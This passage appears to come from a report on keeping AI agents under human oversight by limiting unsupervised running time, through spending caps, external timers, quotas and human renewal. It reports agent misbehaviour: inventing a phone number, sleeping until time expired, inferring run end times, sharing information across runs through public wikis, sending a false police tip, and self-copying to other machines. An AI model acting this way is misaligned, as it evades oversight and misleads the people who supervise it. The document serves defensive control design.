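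Even a provider with full records would need a reason to be suspicious. A company running a profitable agent looks like any other customer, and so does a self-supporting agent that pays on time through a legitimate account. A state that runs agents in its own data centre has no outside provider at all. Theft of computing is more likely to be noticeable, for example as a sudden rise in a customer's use, but a small copy running on a busy machine may go undetected.

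An agent may also cut its own spending, which leaves less of a trace. Bollinger and colleagues describe a trial in which researchers asked an agent to build a phone app and publish it in Apple's store. The agent succeeded for about $1,000, with one human intervention that turned out to be unnecessary. Partway through, without being asked, it reorganised its work and cut its running costs tenfold. It also invented a phone number instead of asking the researchers for the real one, and they found out only when they read the logs afterwards.

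## Setting a limit on unsupervised running time

A company that wants people to supervise its AI agents can set how long an agent may run before a person reviews its work, and have the agent stop at that point, rather than rely on operating costs to prompt a review. Providers already measure spending and can refuse further work once it reaches a set amount, so a spending cap can be part of this arrangement, although it limits running time only loosely.

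| Tool | Who enforces it | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Prepaid credit | the provider's billing system | spending until someone buys more credit |
| Hard spending cap | the provider | spending per month |
| Limits on steps and on agents started | the program that runs the agent | rounds of work, and agents working at once |
| Clock limit | a timer outside the agent | hours of running |
| Chip quota | the cloud provider, or whoever manages the company's own computers | hardware in use at once |
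| Renewal by a named person | that person, and a system that stays stopped until they act | runs in a row |

### Prepaid credit

Most organisations that use Anthropic's models through its pay-by-token service buy credit in advance, according to Anthropic's *How do I pay for my Claude API usage?*. They lose access when the credit runs out. Organisations that are invoiced pay at the end of the month, so they have no balance to run out.

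Automatic refills remove the limit that a prepaid balance sets. OpenAI's *Setting up and managing prepaid API billing* explains that refills are on by default when a customer sets up an account, and Google's *Billing* recommends them to avoid interruptions. The advice makes sense for a business with customers, because an empty Google balance stops every project on the billing account. An agent that drains a shared balance could take the company's product offline. If the agents have a separate account, the company can leave refills off for that account.

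Customers can set a monthly maximum on automatic refills. With $100 in the account and a maximum of $500, the example agent can spend $600, enough for 40 hours. If it starts shortly before the month ends, it can also use the next month's refills and run for 73 hours. OpenAI notes that the maximum doesn't apply to credit bought manually. It also warns that charges can arrive late and push the balance below zero: "Do not rely on the prepaid balance as an instantaneous spending cutoff."

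### Hard spending caps

A spending cap is useful only if it stops the work. OpenAI's *Spend limits* distinguishes alerts, which send a message while the work continues, from hard limits, which make further requests fail. To set a hard limit, a customer must enter a monthly amount and also switch on enforcement. Leaving enforcement off would produce the kind of overrun described earlier, where a Codex user with a $600 limit owed $812.

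Providers can also change what a limit does. In the OpenAI forum thread *Project limits not being respected*, a customer reported that project limits had stopped blocking requests. OpenAI's support staff reportedly confirmed that these limits now only sent notifications, although the documentation still described them as hard limits. OpenAI offers hard limits today, and a customer can easily check that they work by setting a limit of a few dollars on a test project and spending past it.

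Even a working cap takes effect late. Google estimates that its billing data can lag by about ten minutes and warns that agent sessions may overrun a project's cap. The overrun is roughly the delay multiplied by the rate of spending, so a ten-minute delay costs $2.50 for the example agent and about $8,300 for one that spends $50,000 an hour. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, promises only to update the data behind its budget alerts at least once a day, which is consistent with the day's lag described earlier.

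Some costs fall outside the cap. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* says that each cap covers one service in one project. When a cap takes effect, requests in progress finish, and any computers and storage that the customer has rented keep running and adding charges. A cap on model use therefore won't shut down servers that an agent has rented, and it was servers like these that produced the bill for the DN42 scan. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, a limit on an organisation's default workspace may neither count nor stop sessions of Managed Agents, a service for running agents, although the limit for the whole organisation does cover them.

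Monthly caps also reset without anyone's approval. On Google Cloud, a person who manually lifts a cap disables it for the rest of the month unless they also raise the amount. Someone who lifts it on the third of the month to finish an urgent job may leave the project uncapped for four weeks.

### Limits on steps and on agents started

Claude Code has a mode for unattended jobs, in which it carries out a request and exits. Users can limit the number of turns, or rounds of work, in this mode, but Anthropic sets no limit by default. According to Anthropic's developer guide, an agent built on the same software works until the model finishes on its own if it has no limits. Anthropic recommends a budget for agents in regular use.

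Claude Code's budget option stops a run when estimated spending reaches a chosen amount. The program calculates the estimate on the user's computer, so it can differ from the bill. The budget covers helper agents that Claude Code starts, but spending from earlier runs doesn't count toward it when a user resumes a conversation. A $100 budget can therefore allow $500 of spending if the user resumes the job four times. This kind of counter may also miss requests from programs that the agent writes for itself, as Codex's log did.

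A limit on steps is a poor substitute for a limit on time, since a single step can start a program that runs for days.

Limits on the number of agents mostly restrict how many work at once. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, Codex by default allows six agent threads at a time and stops helpers from starting their own helpers. In one type of batch job, it also limits each helper to 30 minutes. But a queue of 826 half-hour tasks, as many as the runaway Codex agent started, would still take 69 hours with six running at a time.

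Claude Code's "ultracode" setting lets the model plan large jobs for many agents without waiting for the user to ask. Turning it on also removes the warning about large jobs and the limit on how many agents the model can run at once, according to Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*.

### Why a spending cap does not fix duration

The longest run that a single, non-renewing cap allows is:

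longest run = cap ÷ lowest burn rate

A $1,000 cap allows 67 hours of running time at $15 an hour. If the same work costs $1.15 an hour a year later, the cap allows 870 hours, or about 36 days, with no change to the settings. The formula uses the lowest burn rate because an agent may switch to a cheaper model or spend most of its time waiting. If it spends 5 cents an hour checking for a reply, $1,000 lasts more than two years.

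The monthly caps that providers offer are weaker still, because they reset each month. A 31-day month has 744 hours, so a cap of $1,000 a month never stops an agent that costs less than $1.34 an hour. An agent that costs $1.15 an hour spends only $856 before the cap resets. At $15 an hour, an agent reaches the cap after 67 hours, but a run that spans the end of the month can last 133 hours. Anthropic caps its standard customers at $500, $1,000 or $200,000 a month, depending on the tier, and customers with custom terms have no cap. Under the $200,000 cap, 17 agents that each cost $15 an hour could run continuously.

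The company needs a separate clock limit, because lowering the cap doesn't solve the problem. To guarantee that an agent costing $1.15 an hour stops within eight hours, the cap would have to be $9.20, which an agent costing $15 an hour would use up in 37 minutes. The company still needs the cap, because an agent that spends $50,000 an hour could spend $400,000 before an eight-hour clock stopped it. An organisation that adopted Bhati's budgets for money, risk and attention would need to add one for time.

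### Clock limits and the AgentTime experiment

The easiest way to set a time limit is to tell the agent how long to work. In *AgentTime*, the experiment whose costs were worked out earlier, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested how well this works. They counted a run as on time if it ended within 5 per cent of the requested time.

| Agent | On time | Early | Late | Typical error | Increase in running time when asked for 16 times as long |
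|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 3% | 34% | 1.18-fold | 12.1-fold |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 13% | 48% | 1.77-fold | 5.0-fold |
| Fable 5.1 | 4% | 55% | 41% | 2.86-fold | 1.9-fold |

An error of 1.18-fold means that an agent asked to work for an hour typically stopped after about 51 or 71 minutes. Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, whatever the instruction, so it tended to run over on short requests and stop early on long ones. In one run, it had 75 seconds for a chemistry question, thought for ten minutes before checking a clock, and answered after 15 minutes. Astra and Sol ran in Codex and Fable ran in Claude Code, but most of the difference remained when Astra and Fable swapped programs, so the difference comes mainly from the models.

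Some agents that stopped on time hadn't worked for the whole period. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, the agent appeared to finish and then slept until the time was up. A sleeping agent costs almost nothing to run, but it still has its passwords and permissions and can wake up.

The agents in the experiment had to fill a set period rather than meet a deadline, so Astra might do better if firmly told to stop by a certain time. Each agent also ran each task only once at each length. Still, the most accurate of the three ran over by more than 5 per cent in a third of its runs, although it had no apparent reason to resist stopping, and an agent that did have a reason could overrun far more.

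The limit therefore has to come from outside the agent, and the experiment's set-up is a good model. The agent worked in a container, a sealed software environment, while a separate program outside it kept time. The agent could read a clock but couldn't change the timer. The program also ended any run that reached a hidden cutoff, set at twice the longest period requested for that task. This happened in 41 of the roughly 2,000 runs.

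Keeping the timer out of agents' reach matters because they may try to track how long they have left. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite an investigation of agents that used an outside signal to work out when their runs would end. These agents are believed to have come from OpenAI's internal runs.

An outside timer can still fail if it stops only the agent's main program. It should also end any programs and helpers the agent started, shut down the machines it rented, and cancel its access keys. If the agent controls equipment, the timer must trigger a safe fallback rather than simply cut the agent off.

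A short limit may prevent less useful work than managers fear. For nearly two-thirds of the tasks in *AgentTime*, an agent got the same score with its longest request as with its shortest, which was usually a sixteenth as long. Its score rose on only about a quarter of the tasks. However, few of the tasks were very long, and only four had requests of more than 8.3 hours. Asking the agent how much time it needs is not a reliable way to set the limit, because forecasts were typically off by a factor of between 2.6 and 3.8, and most were too high.

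### Chip quotas

A chip quota limits how many chips an account or team can use at once. It is especially useful to a company that owns its hardware, because no provider meters its spending. But the limit is coarse, since under the earlier assumptions a quota of one eight-chip server would still let 64 open-weight agents run indefinitely.

For customers who pay by the token, the nearest equivalent is a limit on tokens per minute. In its lowest standard tier, Anthropic allows 500,000 new input tokens and 100,000 output tokens a minute for Fable 5.2. The frontier agent priced earlier at $20 an hour reads about 18,000 new tokens a minute and writes 2,400, so about 27 agents could run at once, at a combined $540 an hour. A company can set a lower limit for a workspace, and a limit of 20,000 new input tokens a minute would allow roughly one agent. Rereading cached text makes up about half of that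 agent's cost but doesn't count toward the input limit.

Quotas limit the damage that a fast-growing fleet can do before somebody notices, but they can also make runs longer. Ten of the example agents exhaust a $1,000 cap in under seven hours. If a quota allows only one to run, the same cap lasts 67 hours.

### Renewal by a named person

A limit guarantees human attention only if a person has to act before the work resumes. Naming that person makes it clear who should look. If they don't respond, the system should stay stopped.

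Existing tools support this only in part. On Anthropic's enterprise plan, staff can request higher spending limits, and administrators can handle the queue of requests through software, using a special access key. A company could therefore write a program that approves every request. When a cap takes effect on Google Cloud, every billing administrator and project owner gets an email explaining how to lift it, so any of them could restart an agent without knowing what it had done.

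Approval can also become permanent. In Claude Code's automatic-approval mode, Anthropic asks the user to approve the first large multi-agent job, and that approval covers all later ones. In other modes, the user can choose not to be asked again about a particular saved job. Both are convenient for repeated work, but neither would count as a person renewing the approval.

### A worked example

Suppose the example agent repairs a company's software overnight. Its changes reach customers 12 hours after it makes them, and until then the company can undo them without harm. An engineer arrives at 9 a.m., needs two hours to review the night's work and may need another hour to undo a bad change.

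1. **The longest unwatched period.** The review and any repair take three of the 12 hours, which leaves nine. The company chooses eight to allow a margin.
2. **The start time.** The agent runs from one in the morning until nine, when the engineer arrives. If it ran from six in the evening until two, it would still stop after eight hours, but a bad change made at six would reach customers three hours before anyone looked. The period that matters ends when a person looks, not when the agent stops.
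3. **The clock limit.** At a quarter to nine, a scheduling program on a separate machine warns the agent to save its work. At nine it ends the run and cancels the agent's keys.
4. **The number of agents.** The company allows four at once, which limits the burn rate to about $60 an hour. A ten-minute delay in billing then costs at most $10.
5. **The spending cap.** A normal night costs 8 × $15 = $120, so the company sets a budget of $180 per run. Four agents would use that up in three hours, while one agent would reach the clock limit first. A hard monthly limit of $3,000, on a project that nothing else uses, covers 22 normal nights ($2,640) and serves as a backstop.
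6. **Renewal.** The engineer reviews the changes and then authorises the next run. If the engineer is ill, or nobody is working the next day, the agent doesn't start.

If the operating cost fell to $1.15 an hour, the $180 budget would last about 157 hours, but the time limit would still stop the agent after eight hours. The review costs $200, more than the computing before it, so the company has to justify the review by the harm it could prevent.

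### What the limits leave open

The nine-hour figure is valid only if none of the agent's actions take effect in less than 12 hours. An email to a customer takes effect immediately, as did the false tip that an agent sent to the Philadelphia police, which cost a few cents to send. No unsupervised period is short enough for the company to catch such actions before they take effect, so it has to block them or require approval before each one.

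Some harm also continues after the agent stops. In Palisade's test, an open-weight model copied itself to three other machines in under three hours, and a timer that stopped the original would not have stopped the copies. The company therefore has to restrict which machines the agent can reach.

A series of short runs can also add up to a long one if each leaves notes for the next. Engineers often want this because it lets an agent resume its work in the morning. But the notes could also carry an unwanted plan forward. The investigation that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite reported that the agents used public wikis to share information between runs. Whoever renews a run should read what the agent has saved for the next one.

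Reviews can become a formality as the number of runs grows. Ten agents working around the clock under an eight-hour limit need 30 renewals a day. If each review took two hours, they would take 60 hours of staff time a day. Managers would be tempted to cut each review to five minutes, which is only enough time to read a tiny fraction of what an agent writes in eight hours. A company can test whether its reviewers are paying attention by occasionally planting a harmless but obvious fault in the work and recording whether they refuse to renew the run.

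### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer should ask for evidence with each answer, such as the log of a test in which the limit stopped a run.

1. How long may the system run before a person looks at its work, and what possible harm determines that period?
2. What ends the run, and can the agent change it?
3. Does the stop also end helpers, background programs, rented machines and access keys, and is it safe at any point in the work?
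4. Does the spending limit refuse further work or only send an alert?
5. Which costs fall outside the limit, and does it refill or reset automatically?
6. How long would the money last at the lowest burn rate, including time spent waiting?
7. How many agents can run at once, and which settings remove that limit?
8. Who must approve the next run, what do they examine first, and what happens if they don't respond?
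9. What serious harm could the agent do before the limit takes effect, and what blocks it?
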